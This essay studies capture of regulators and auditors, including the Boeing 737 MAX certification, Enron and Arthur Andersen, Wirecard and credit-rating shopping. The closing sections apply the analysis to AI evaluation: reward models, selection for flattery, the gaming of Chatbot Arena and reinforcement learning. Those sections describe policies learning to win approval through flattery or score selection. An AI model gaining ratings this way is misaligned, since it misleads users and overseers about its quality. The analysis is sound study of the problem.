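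These studies conflict less than they appear to, because the patent study compares how examiners treated a future employer with how they treated other firms, while the SEC study mostly measures lawyers' general toughness. An official could build a reputation for rigour and still go easy on one company. Elisabeth Kempf's research on credit-rating analysts, which Chicago Booth also describes, found roughly this pattern. Analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate than their colleagues overall, but less accurate about the companies they went on to join. An agency that tracked only its staff's average toughness would miss leniency towards a future employer.

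### Information that only the firm has

A regulator with no personal stake in a company may still depend on the company's knowledge. For example, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) found that federal rules had left many critical drilling decisions to industry, without review by the Minerals Management Service. No rule required a negative-pressure test, in which a crew lowers the pressure inside a well to see whether oil or gas leaks in. The Deepwater Horizon crew did run one, and their misreading of the result was a major contributor to the blowout. The rules on testing the cement that sealed the well were also minimal.

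KUNC's *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched* (2011) quotes a commission co-chair as saying that offshore drilling regulators had been "consistently outmatched" and lacked the expertise to enforce the rules. The regulators also had a conflict of interest that the oil companies didn't create. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported that their agency collected the government's revenue from offshore drilling, which gave it what the commission called a "built-in incentive" to promote the industry.

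There is no evidence linking the gifts at Lake Charles to the blowout. The Inspector General's staff completed their report three weeks before the explosion, and most of the gifts they documented dated from before 2007. The staff showed that inspectors took gifts, and the commission showed that the agency left technical decisions to the companies. The claim that gifts made inspectors lenient is an inference, and the claim that they helped cause the disaster is a much weaker one.

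A confidential source made a related allegation, also unproven, that inspectors let company staff fill in inspection forms in pencil and then went over the writing in ink. Investigators checked 556 files and found a few with both pencil and ink, but couldn't tell whether anyone had altered them fraudulently. A lead inspector said that inspectors often used pencil themselves.

### Delegated work

In some industries, regulators rely on companies as a matter of official policy. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that new aircraft designs are safe, but for more than 50 years it has let manufacturers' own employees do some of the work. These employees know the designs best, and regulators in other countries also use manufacturers' employees. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. American airlines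 have had an excellent safety record under this system, with only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blamed both Boeing and the FAA. In 2013 the FAA had delegated 28 of the plane's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the plane, Boeing was responsible for 79 of 91 tasks.

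Boeing employees known as authorized representatives carried out these tasks on the FAA's behalf. The committee found several occasions on which they knew something important but apparently didn't pass it on:

- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
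- In 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might lead to more certification work and pilot training. A representative agreed to the plan.
- In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing didn't properly address them, and the representative didn't inform the FAA.

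The representatives were in much the same position as the agency in Laffont and Tirole's model, which finds proof and decides whether to report it, except that the firm paid the representatives' salaries. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The evidence shows extensive delegation and a failure to pass on safety information, but not why each representative stayed silent. It is reasonable to infer from the survey that they feared for their jobs, but the committee also noted that staying silent sometimes broke no rule. A representative might have thought that raising a problem inside Boeing was enough.

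The committee called the outcome "regulatory capture". Under Carpenter and Moss's definition, that label is easier to defend for some findings than for others. An agency that approves a design because the company withheld information has been misled, but it may not have been serving the company. Yet FAA managers also overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing on the 737 MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787. These managers had heard the objections, so ignorance doesn't explain their decisions well. The committee's claim that they acted to serve Boeing's business interests is still an inference about motive. Boeing replied that it had "learned many hard lessons", according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020), and both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules, which would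 mean that the rules themselves allowed a dangerous dependence.

### A shared outlook

Kwak's idea of cultural capture could explain why officials side with a company even when they have nothing to gain. The manager of the Lake Charles office told investigators, "Obviously, we're all oil industry." Almost all of his inspectors had worked for oil companies, many had grown up in the same towns as the people they inspected, and some had been friends with them since childhood. The companies hadn't created these ties, but the ties could weaken an inspection as much as a gift would.

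Regulators who share an industry's outlook can also share its mistakes. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, found that both the oil industry and the authorities had put too much trust in the blowout preventer, the device meant to seal a well in an emergency. Even an honest inspector won't catch a company's error if he believes the same thing, and a reward model built from the same model family as the policy it scores might miss the policy's errors for a similar reason. But a shared belief alone doesn't show that regulators got it from the industry, since officials and engineers may have drawn the same wrong conclusion from the same reports.

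One test for a shared outlook is to compare officials who came from industry with those who didn't. deHaan and colleagues did this in a smaller sample and found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had worked at private law firms and those who hadn't. Connections to a particular company may matter more. Barbosa and Straub's study of health purchasing in Brazil, cited by De Chiara and Schwarz, found that when people moved from private suppliers into government, the government bought more from their former employers and paid higher prices.

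## Auditor independence and the failure of Arthur Andersen

Auditors are paid by the companies they audit, whereas regulators, even those close to an industry, usually get their salaries from the government. Companies that sell shares to the public have to publish accounts and hire an outside accounting firm to examine them. The firm then tells investors whether, in its opinion, the accounts present the company's finances fairly. An auditor that objects to something upsets the managers it works with all year, who often have some say in whether it is hired again.

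### Finding a misstatement and reporting it

In 1981 the economist Linda DeAngelo proposed a definition of audit quality that is still one of the two most cited, as Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng note in *Measuring Audit Quality*. Quality is the probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting and reports it:

audit quality = (chance of finding a misstatement) × (chance of reporting it, once found).

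An auditor's chance of finding a misstatement depends on skill, effort and access to records. Independence is the chance that the auditor will report a misstatement after finding it.

An auditor that finds 80% of misstatements and reports 90% of what it finds will expose 72% of them. A more skilful auditor that finds 95% but reports only half of what it finds will expose 47.5%. Investors can't observe either rate. When a company collapses after its auditor has approved the accounts, they know that something went wrong, but not whether the auditor missed the problem or kept quiet about it. Better training can help only with the first failure, and stricter rules on conflicts of interest only with the second.

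### The value of keeping a client

DeAngelo also explained why an auditor has a strong incentive to keep a client. The first audit of a company is expensive because the auditor has to learn the business, and changing auditors takes the company time and money. In later years the existing auditor can therefore charge more than its costs and still be cheaper than a new one. The auditor would lose that profit if the company replaced it. The argument needs only some profit that depends on keeping the client, so it holds even if, as early critics objected, nobody had demonstrated large savings from experience.

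Suppose, with invented numbers, that an audit brings in $1 million of profit a year. The client might leave anyway, and money is worth less the later it arrives, so the auditor values each future year's profit at 80% of the previous year's. The future profits are then worth $0.8 million + $0.64 million + $0.51 million and so on, or $4 million in total. If the auditor finds a misstatement and reporting it raises the chance of dismissal by 50 percentage points, reporting costs the auditor $2 million on average.

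Silence has a cost too. If the misstatement comes out later, the auditor might lose $100 million in damages and departing clients. If there is a 1% chance of that, silence costs $1 million on average and is the cheaper choice. If the chance is 3%, silence costs $3 million and the auditor does better to report. More generally, an auditor that cares only about money will report when

pL > dV,

where p is the chance of exposure, L is the loss if it happens, d is how much reporting raises the chance of dismissal, and V is the value of keeping the client. In the example, the auditor breaks even when p is 2%.

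If the same client also buys consulting that earns the auditor $3 million a year, V rises to $16 million and the break-even chance of exposure rises to 8%. The auditor will now stay silent about problems it would otherwise have reported. But the formula treats all income alike, so an extra $3 million of profit from auditing would have the same effect.

Large audit firms have more to lose from a scandal, because their other clients may leave. DeAngelo thought this would make them more independent. However, a client that is minor for a large firm may still provide much of the income of one of its local offices. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) tested whether offices were more lenient with their larger clients. It found that, among companies in financial difficulty, an office's larger clients were more likely to receive a warning that they might not survive. The study attributed this to auditors protecting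 their reputations.

The formula also treats the firm as a single decision-maker, but the partner in charge of a client has his own interests. Suppose that losing the client would cost the partner $2 million in future earnings, so that reporting costs him $1 million on average. If the misstatement comes out, the firm loses $100 million, but the partner personally loses only $5 million. He breaks even when the chance of exposure is 20%, while the firm, even with its consulting income, breaks even at 8%. If the chance is between 8% and 20%, he will stay silent even though the firm would be better off if he reported. An audit firm can protect itself by letting colleagues with no stake in the client overrule him. Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, had a group of specialists who could have played that role.

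### The evidence on consulting fees

In 2001 American companies began disclosing how much they paid their auditors for auditing and how much for other services, which let researchers test whether the fees for other services were associated with leniency. Two teams published opposite answers in 2002.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, looked for two signs that managers had adjusted their profits. One was earnings that only just met or beat analysts' forecasts. The other was unusual accruals. Accruals are revenues and costs that a company records before any cash changes hands, such as an estimate of the bills customers won't pay. Researchers use a statistical model to predict a company's normal accruals and treat the remainder as discretionary. Companies that paid their auditors more for nonaudit services showed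 more of both signs, while companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer.

DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002), in *Do Non–Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, found no significant association between the fees a company paid its auditor and whether the auditor issued a going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive the coming year. This held for audit fees, fees for other services and total fees. No client wants such a warning, so these opinions are a fairly direct test of whether an auditor will deliver bad news.

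Both results could be right. A company close to failure is likely to end up in court, so its auditor faces a high chance of exposure and has good reason to speak up. A healthy company that nudges its profits up to meet a forecast will probably never attract attention, so the formula above predicts more leniency toward it. But the accruals result also has an innocent explanation, because a company that is growing fast or reorganising may need more consulting and also have unusual accruals. Finding no association doesn't prove there is none, and *Non-Audit Service Fees and Audit Quality* points out that the usual measures may be too crude to detect an effect.

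Two decades of further research have mostly failed to confirm the fear that auditors do worse audits when they also sell the client other services. *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality* (Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano, 2023) reviews the studies and finds no clear evidence of harm to actual audit quality. The studies do show that people trust an audit less when the auditor earns more from other work, although tax advice causes less concern.

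Audits in general also look better in some data than their critics suggest. The American audit regulator has reported deficiencies in 46% of inspections, a rate its chair called "unacceptably high". In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) counted how often accounts turned out to be materially wrong, and called the accuracy of audit opinions "extraordinarily high". They estimated that disclosures of serious errors wiped out about 2.5 basis points of market value a year, or $2.50 for every $10,000 of shares. Both findings can be true, because an auditor can do too little checking on accounts that happen to be right. But the count of wrong accounts leaves out any errors that nobody found.

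These studies also measure averages. If consulting fees corrupted one audit in a thousand, the correlations would hardly change, but that one audit could matter a great deal.

### Enron's partnerships

Enron, an energy company in Houston, was the seventh-largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt on 2 December 2001. Most of what follows comes from two investigations. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) wrote the *Report of Investigation* for Enron's own board. They couldn't compel anyone to talk, and saw only some of Andersen's papers. Winokur had been an Enron director since 1985, so only the other two judged the board's conduct. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) drew on interviews with 13 directors and more than a million pages of subpoenaed documents.

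Much of the trouble came from a rule about special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships that a business sets up for a particular transaction. Enron could leave such an entity's debts off its own balance sheet if an independent owner controlled the entity and had invested at least 3% of the entity's assets, with that money remaining at risk. An entity with $100 million of assets therefore needed only $3 million from an independent owner and could borrow the other $97 million.

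Enron's entities failed even this test. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy a pension fund out of a joint venture so that the fund would invest in a larger one. Enron needed a new outside partner to keep the first venture's debt off its books, but couldn't find one. Instead, Chewco, a new partnership run by Enron employee Michael Kopper, bought the pension fund's share almost entirely with borrowed money. Because Chewco had too little outside capital, the venture's debt belonged on Enron's balance sheet, but Enron left it off for four years.

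Kopper reported to Andrew Fastow, Enron's chief financial officer. In 1999 Enron's board let Fastow manage two partnerships of his own, LJM1 and LJM2, which did business with Enron. He could influence both sides of a deal, and he made at least $30 million from the partnerships. Near the end of two quarters in 1999, the partnerships bought stakes in seven assets that Enron wanted off its books. Enron later bought back five of the seven, and the partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset had apparently fallen in value.

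The largest deals looked like insurance against a fall in the value of shares Enron owned in other companies. Enron had already counted the rising prices of these shares as profit, so a fall would have meant reporting a loss. Entities called the Raptors, with some outside money from LJM2, promised to compensate Enron for any fall, but they had mostly Enron's own stock to pay with. Suppose Enron's shares in another company drop from $100 million to $40 million, so the entity owes Enron $60 million. If the entity holds Enron stock worth $80 million, it can pay. If Enron's stock has halved in the meantime, the entity has only $40 million and Enron is left with a $20 million loss. Even when the entity can pay, it only gives back what Enron put in, so nobody else has taken on the risk.

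In the second half of 2000, the Raptors provided $532 million of Enron's $650 million in reported pre-tax earnings. Then both sets of shares fell. Two of the Raptors could no longer cover what they owed, so in March 2001 Enron supported them with more than $800 million of contracts for its own stock. Powers and colleagues estimated that the Raptor deals inflated Enron's earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters.

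### Andersen's fees and its doubts

Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, of which about $27 million was for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen billed $5.7 million for its work on the LJM and Chewco partnership deals, on top of its normal audit fees, so its auditors had to judge structures that the firm had helped to design. Members of Enron's audit committee told the Senate subcommittee that they took comfort in Andersen's combined roles, and their chairman saw a significant benefit in having Andersen help design the most complex deals from the start.

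Andersen's staff had doubts early on. When Fastow proposed his first partnership in May 1999, Benjamin Neuhausen, one of the firm's accounting specialists, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron audit, that the idea was terrible from a business point of view. "Conflicts galore," he added. Duncan agreed but said Andersen would accept the venture if Enron's chief executive, general counsel and board approved it. The board did so with little debate. Andersen's internal reviews for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the firm's "maximum" risk category.

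Accounts differ on whether Andersen passed these doubts on to the board. Before a meeting with the board's audit committee in February 1999, Duncan wrote of Enron's accounting practices: "Obviously, we are on board with all of these, but many push limits". A lawyer for his colleague Thomas Bauer said the auditors discussed this with the committee. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, remembered hearing that the deals were complex, but said Andersen usually expressed comfort with them. Either way, Enron's investors relied on the audits, and Andersen issued a clean opinion every year.

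On 5 February 2001, 14 senior Andersen partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an e-mail that one of them sent the next day, they discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest and the size of the LJM deals, and described some of Enron's profits as "intelligent gambling". They decided to keep the client because Andersen appeared to have the right people and processes to manage the risk. According to Fox News (2015), the partners also estimated that Enron's fees could reach $100 million a year. A week later, Duncan told the audit committee that Andersen had reviewed Enron's disclosures about the LJM deals and would approve the accounts.

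Carl Bass had been objecting for longer than that. He worked in the Professional Standards Group, the specialists who advised Andersen's other auditors on difficult accounting questions. The Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999* describes e-mails in which he questioned the income Enron was recording and its use of its own stock to back contracts. He didn't always prevail. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes a message in which he recalled that he and a superior had both had concerns about a deal, but "the client's proposed accounting nonetheless was sustained."

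In March 2001, Andersen took Bass off Enron work at Enron's request. Fox News' *Andersen Partner Duncan Pushed the Rules* reports Bass's testimony that Enron found him too "cynical" about its transactions. Duncan told Bass that he had appealed to Enron on his behalf, but that Richard Causey, Enron's chief accounting officer, wouldn't change his mind. Bass was upset that a client was telling the firm which of its experts the audit team could consult. Enron was propping up the Raptors that month, though the timing alone doesn't show that this was why it wanted him removed. Companies sometimes look for a new auditor who will accept their accounting, a practice called opinion shopping, but Enron got rid of a critic without changing firms.

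### The restatement and the shredding

Enron ended the Raptors that September, and on 16 October it announced a $544 million charge against earnings and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. The reduction was mostly due to accounting errors. Andersen had insisted on correcting them after concluding that a method it had previously supported broke the rules. In November, Enron corrected its accounts back to 1997 because Chewco and an LJM1 entity had never had enough outside money.

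| | Net income first reported | Reduction | Increase in reported debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105m | $28m | $711m |
| 1998 | $703m | $133m | $561m |
| 1999 | $893m | $248m | $685m |
| 2000 | $979m | $99m | $628m |

The corrections removed $508 million, or about 19%, of the profit Enron had reported over the four years. They exclude the Raptors, which is why the figure for 2000 looks so small.

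By then, Andersen's staff were destroying documents. On 12 October, Nancy Temple, an Andersen lawyer, had e-mailed a Houston partner about the firm's policy on keeping and discarding files. According to The CFO's *Andersen threatened by email*, Duncan held a meeting on 23 October, the day after Enron announced that the SEC was asking questions, and approved shredding and deletion. SCOTUSblog's *Decision in Arthur Andersen v. United States* notes that Andersen officials told employees to follow the document policy even though the firm knew that an SEC investigation was imminent.

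Prosecutors charged the whole firm with obstructing justice, and a jury in Houston convicted it on 15 June 2002. Clients had already been leaving, and Andersen stopped auditing public companies that summer.

In *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005), the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The law made it a crime to "corruptly" persuade someone to withhold or destroy documents. *Supreme Court Overturns Arthur Andersen's Conviction for Destroying Enron-Related Documents* (2005) quotes the Court's finding that the jury instructions "failed to convey the requisite consciousness of wrongdoing". The jury could therefore have convicted Andersen without deciding that anyone there knew they were doing wrong. The Court didn't find that the shredding was innocent, and neither the conviction nor its reversal settled whether Andersen had audited Enron honestly.

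### What the record supports

None of these documents records Andersen trading its approval for Enron's fees, although that is a common reading of the case. The e-mail about the February meeting gives a different reason for keeping the client. Andersen certainly had a financial motive, since it expected the fees to almost double, and it kept approving accounts that its own partners were uneasy about. Its chief executive, Joseph Berardino, dismissed the idea that the fees had bought Andersen's silence on television, the magazine CFO reported. He had a point about the firm as a whole, because Enron supplied well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of roughly $9 billion, and no sensible firm would knowingly risk its existence for that.

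The money seems to have mattered more in Houston, where Bass said Enron was the office's largest client. Duncan's career depended on that client in a way that Andersen's future did not. He may also have believed what he told the audit committee, since people often persuade themselves of conclusions that suit them.

Consulting made up only about half of the income Andersen had to protect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, but an earlier ban would still have left Andersen with $25 million a year in audit fees. When Senator Susan Collins asked Jaedicke whether he had ever known an auditor to admit that it was too close to management, he said no and added that such an auditor "would not last very long".

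There is better evidence that the partners responsible for Enron could override Andersen's experts. Bass's e-mails show that this happened at least once, and federal prosecutors alleged in their indictment that the Enron team "directly contravened" accounting methods that the specialists had approved. But the Houston partners didn't act alone. Senior partners knew about the main problems when they voted to keep the client, and Bass's own group took him off the work after Enron asked for his removal. A firm doesn't really have internal critics if a client can choose them. Enron's request also meets the part of Carpenter and Moss's test that requires the checked party to have acted to influence its checker.

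Bass's record is mixed, though, because the Texas board that licenses accountants later stripped both him and Bauer of their licences for violating professional standards in their audits. AP's *Accountants, Texas Board Still at Odds Over Enron* reported that the decision was still in dispute nearly a decade after the collapse.

Andersen blamed both its own honest mistakes and deception by Enron. Accountancy Age's *Andersen in second Enron probe* (2001) reported that Andersen had admitted to Congress that it made an error of professional judgement about one of the partnerships, but said that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco. The evidence on Chewco is inconclusive. Powers and colleagues couldn't determine whether carelessness or self-interest had caused the error, and said that Andersen had declined to discuss it. In the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse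 at Enron*, an Andersen spokesman replied that the Powers committee had rebuffed the firm's offers of information and that its conclusions were "extremely self-serving". That criticism has some basis, because a committee of Enron's board had reasons to blame the auditor.

Deception can't explain Andersen's failure on the Raptors, however, because Andersen had helped to design them and Bass had pointed out that they relied on Enron's own stock. In DeAngelo's terms, Andersen may have failed to find the problem with Chewco, but with the Raptors it mainly failed to report the problem. No single cause explains all of Andersen's bad opinions. The strongest conclusion the record allows is that Andersen knew enough about the Raptors to object publicly, had a financial reason not to, and had an internal structure that made it easy to keep quiet.

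### Wirecard

A later case shows how an auditor can fail without a large consulting business to protect. EY, another of the world's largest accounting firms, approved the accounts of the German payments company Wirecard for about a decade. In June 2020 it refused to approve the 2019 accounts because it couldn't confirm that €1.9 billion of Wirecard's cash existed. The money was supposedly in bank accounts in the Philippines, but the banks there said the account documents were fake. Wirecard filed for insolvency within days.

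The Financial Times reported that, between 2016 and 2018, EY failed to ask a Singapore bank directly whether it held large sums for Wirecard, and relied instead on documents from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly looked after the money. EY said it was the victim of an elaborate fraud. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator found that EY had breached its professional duties, fined it €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest.

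EY still had an audit fee to lose, and wanting to keep the client may have made its staff less inclined to press for an answer. But its best-documented failure was in detecting the fraud. EY accepted evidence that came through the company it was auditing, when it could have asked the bank.

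## Whether capture requires intent

Enron acted on purpose when it asked Andersen to take Carl Bass off its work, but Bass never agreed to go easy on Enron. The Lake Charles inspector who wrote that he wouldn't have cited his friends anyway was knowingly lenient, and by his own account the gifts made no difference. So either the checked party or the corrector can have an intent the other lacks. Verdicts can also drift in the checked party's favour when neither intends it. Carpenter and Moss wouldn't call this capture, because the industry hasn't set out to change anything. But it may be the most relevant case for AI, since raters rarely mean to reward bad answers, and a policy can learn to win approval without planning to.

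### Honest agencies and inflated ratings

Credit-rating agencies tell investors how risky a bond or similar asset is. The issuer, meaning the company that sells the asset, usually pays for the rating. After the financial crisis of 2008, many people suspected that agencies had inflated their ratings to please the issuers. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, showed that published ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Their model works as follows:

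1. An issuer buys a private rating from an agency. The rating equals the asset's true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be too low as too high.
2. Having seen it, the issuer may buy a second rating from another agency.
3. The issuer publishes both ratings, one or neither.
4. Investors bid for the asset using whatever the issuer has published.

A second published rating makes the asset seem less risky, which raises its price. But a much lower second rating also makes the asset seem less valuable, so the issuer does better to hide it. Hiding the rating is one form of evaluator shopping, which means either obtaining several verdicts and keeping the most favourable, or anticipating the verdicts and choosing the evaluator likely to give the most favourable one.

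If the errors follow a bell curve, two independent ratings of the same asset differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. Their midpoint is correct on average, and the higher rating is half the difference above it. An issuer that always publishes only the higher rating therefore overstates the asset's value by an average of 0.56 standard deviations. The overstatement grows when the issuer has more ratings to choose from. The table shows the overstatement for two invented assets, one simple and one complex.

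| Ratings obtained | Average excess of the best rating, in standard deviations | Simple asset, standard deviation $1 | Complex asset, standard deviation $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | $0.56 | $2.82 |
| 3 | 0.85 | $0.85 | $4.23 |
| 5 | 1.16 | $1.16 | $5.81 |

In Skreta and Veldkamp's model, the issuer sometimes publishes both ratings or none, so the exact bias differs from these figures, but its direction is the same. Agencies disagree more about complex assets, so the best rating available to the issuer is higher. More competition among agencies increases the bias because the issuer has more ratings to choose from. Complexity increases shopping only up to a point, because the issuer has no reason to buy ratings so imprecise that investors learn almost nothing from them. In the paper's numerical example, the issuer buys one rating for a simple asset, then two, then one, and finally none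 as the asset becomes more complex.

The result depends on investors taking published ratings at face value. An investor who knew that the issuer had obtained five ratings could subtract the expected excess. If investors treated every missing rating as bad news, issuers would have to publish them all. Skreta and Veldkamp argue that assets had become more complex quite suddenly, and that investors were judging ratings by their record on simpler ones. That's a reasonable explanation for a few years of inflated ratings, but a weaker one for inflation that lasts for decades.

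In the model, requiring issuers to publish every rating removes the bias without making any agency more honest. Having investors commission the ratings also reduces the bias, but it could destroy the market for ratings.

History provides a partial test of the issuer-pays system. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while Standard & Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that Moody's ratings were higher on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. This shows that it matters who pays, but not that issuers were shopping, since the agency's analysts may have become more generous to their new clients. Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz came closer to testing for shopping.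 They found that complex securities rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later, as the theory would predict if issuers had avoided or hidden a less favourable second opinion.

### Companies that change auditors

A company can replace an auditor that is about to object, though it normally can't buy several audits and publish only one. Early American studies concluded that switching was futile, because new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) explains that the new auditor's opinion should instead be compared with the one the old auditor would have given that same year. If a company in decline has a 60% chance of a bad opinion from its old auditor this year and a 45% chance from a new one, it gains by switching, even if both chances are higher than last year's.

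Lennox therefore estimated how likely each company was to receive a bad opinion if it kept its auditor and if it changed auditors. He then tested whether companies tended to switch when switching made a bad opinion less likely. In research published in 2000, he had found that British companies did. He found the same pattern in American data for 1996–98, which covered 828 dismissals and 18,445 cases in which a company kept its auditor. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140, which is 0.7% of all the cases.

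Lennox inferred the motive from the pattern, since he couldn't observe managers' intentions. But two findings make deliberate shopping more plausible. The dismissals that his method attributed to shopping came later in the reporting period than others, when managers could better predict the old auditor's opinion. Audit committees were also more likely to disapprove of these dismissals. Independent members then tended to leave the committees that had disapproved, either because managers pushed them out or because they didn't want to be associated with the decision.

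Later studies differ on how widespread shopping is and whether it is dishonest. *Opinion-shopping* (Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues, 2022) applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies and found successful shopping between audit firms but none between partners. DeFond and Zhang found that companies that switched were looking for auditors who would allow opportunistic accounting. But *Opinion Shopping through Same-Firm Audit Office Switches* (2019) examined American companies that moved to a different office of the same audit firm. These companies also avoided going-concern warnings, but the successful shoppers tended to have a low risk of bankruptcy and chose offices that gave few false alarms. Their later accounts were also of higher quality than those of unsuccessful shoppers. A healthy company may therefore shop because it expects its current auditor to give a false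 warning.

Even self-interested opinion shopping by managers doesn't always harm investors. Lennox (1998), in *Bankruptcy, Auditor Switching and Audit Failure*, found that British managers switched auditors to avoid bad reports, but didn't conclude that this necessarily harmed investors. He also warned that forcing companies to change auditors regularly could make audits less accurate, because a new auditor knows less about the company. More competition isn't an obvious remedy either. The Trusted Professional, an American accountants' publication, reported research linking greater competition between audit firms to more opinion shopping, as one would expect from Skreta and Veldkamp's model.

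### Auditors who lean without noticing

The rating agencies in that model have no bias, which is probably unrealistic for people with clients. Don Moore, Max Bazerman and colleagues tested whether people favour a client without intending to. In one experiment, participants read the same information about a fictional company and estimated its value. Those who played the seller's auditor gave higher estimates than those who played the buyer's auditor, even in private estimates where they were paid for accuracy.

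A short role-play can't show how large this bias is in real audits, where firms have review procedures and a faulty opinion can lead to a lawsuit. But it shows that auditors can be lenient without a corrupt bargain, and it fits what is known about David Duncan, who may have believed his own reassurances about Enron. Heavier penalties for lying would do little to correct an auditor who believes his own opinion.

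### Selection among companies

These examples still involve some intent. The issuer in Skreta and Veldkamp's model knowingly hides the lower rating, and many of the companies in Lennox's data presumably knew why they were changing auditors. Someone could fairly object that the examples only place the intent with the party being checked instead of the corrector.

But the same result can arise when companies make no choice. Imagine 1,000 companies of equal size that never change auditors. By chance, half have lenient auditors and half have strict ones. Lenient audits make a company look safer, so it borrows more cheaply and grows 5% a year faster than companies with strict auditors. After 20 years, the companies with lenient auditors do 73% of the business. The typical investor now relies on a more lenient audit than before, even though no company sought out a lenient auditor and no auditor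 lowered its standards.

This example is not based on data, and selection can also work against leniency. Andersen lost its clients and stopped auditing public companies after the Enron scandal. Leniency spreads only if its rewards come sooner, or more reliably, than its penalties. A company might grow for ten years on flattering accounts before anyone discovers a problem, and in that time its competitors may copy its methods without knowing that the auditor contributed to its growth.

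### Choosing model versions and raters

AI developers make similar selections. Suppose a developer trains five versions of an assistant, has thousands of users rate each one, and releases the version with the highest rating. Users like accurate answers, but they also like flattery. Suppose differences in accuracy and flattery independently add variation to the ratings, with standard deviations of 3 and 4 points respectively. The ratings then have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the winner will on average be 5.8 points above the mean, with about 2.1 of those points coming from accuracy and 3.7 from flattery. The developer has therefore selected more for flattery than for accuracy, which can happen without anyone intending it.

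With fewer users, luck would also contribute to the winner's score. The developer could remove the effect of luck by testing the winner again on new users, but this wouldn't remove the effect of flattery, because the new users would enjoy being flattered too.

Selection can continue after a model is deployed if customers keep the systems that please them and drop the rest. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses evolutionary theory to describe a group of deployed copies or successive versions of an AI agent in this way. In its model, the behaviour that spreads is the one that makes the group grow fastest in the long run.

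A developer can also select its raters, and might stop hiring people who often disagree with the majority, on the reasonable assumption that many of them are careless. But suppose that 20 of 100 raters check an answer's citations and the other 80 don't. When a response contains an invented citation, the 20 reject it and the 80 approve it. If the developer drops the 20, approval of such responses rises from 80% to 100%, although the responses haven't changed. Checking raters' judgments against known correct answers, instead of against each other, would avoid this mistake.

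The best-documented case of selection in AI evaluation concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models, and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and then choose which scores to publish. In one month before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta tested 27 private variants.

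If 27 variants were equally good, the best score among them would exceed their true score by an average of 2.0 standard deviations of the measurement error. Meta's variants presumably differed in quality, so part of any gain from choosing the best was real. Singh and colleagues used simulations and their own private variants to show that choosing the best score raises a company's position on the leaderboard. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the leaderboard's data. In their experiment, training a model on more of this data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

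Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, which competes with these companies. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models was appearing in fewer contests than rivals' models. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed parts of the analysis and replied that a company isn't treated unfairly just because another one submits more models for testing. That reply addresses the charge of favouritism better than it addresses the statistical point. If every company tested 27 variants, the rankings might be fair, but the scores would still be too high.

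The voters were in the same position as Skreta and Veldkamp's honest agencies. They didn't know which model they were judging and had no reason to favour Meta. Singh and colleagues think some of the problems may have developed gradually, as the organisers made one concession after another to large companies. For the companies, trying several versions and releasing the best is ordinary product development. The paper's main recommendation is that the leaderboard permanently publish every score, including those of private variants. The same rule removes the bias in Skreta and Veldkamp's model, and nobody would have to prove a motive to apply it.

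### Training as selection

Reinforcement learning makes this kind of selection at every update, thousands of times in all. Training a policy has measurably different effects from just picking its best responses, but in both cases a trait can spread because it happens to accompany a high score.

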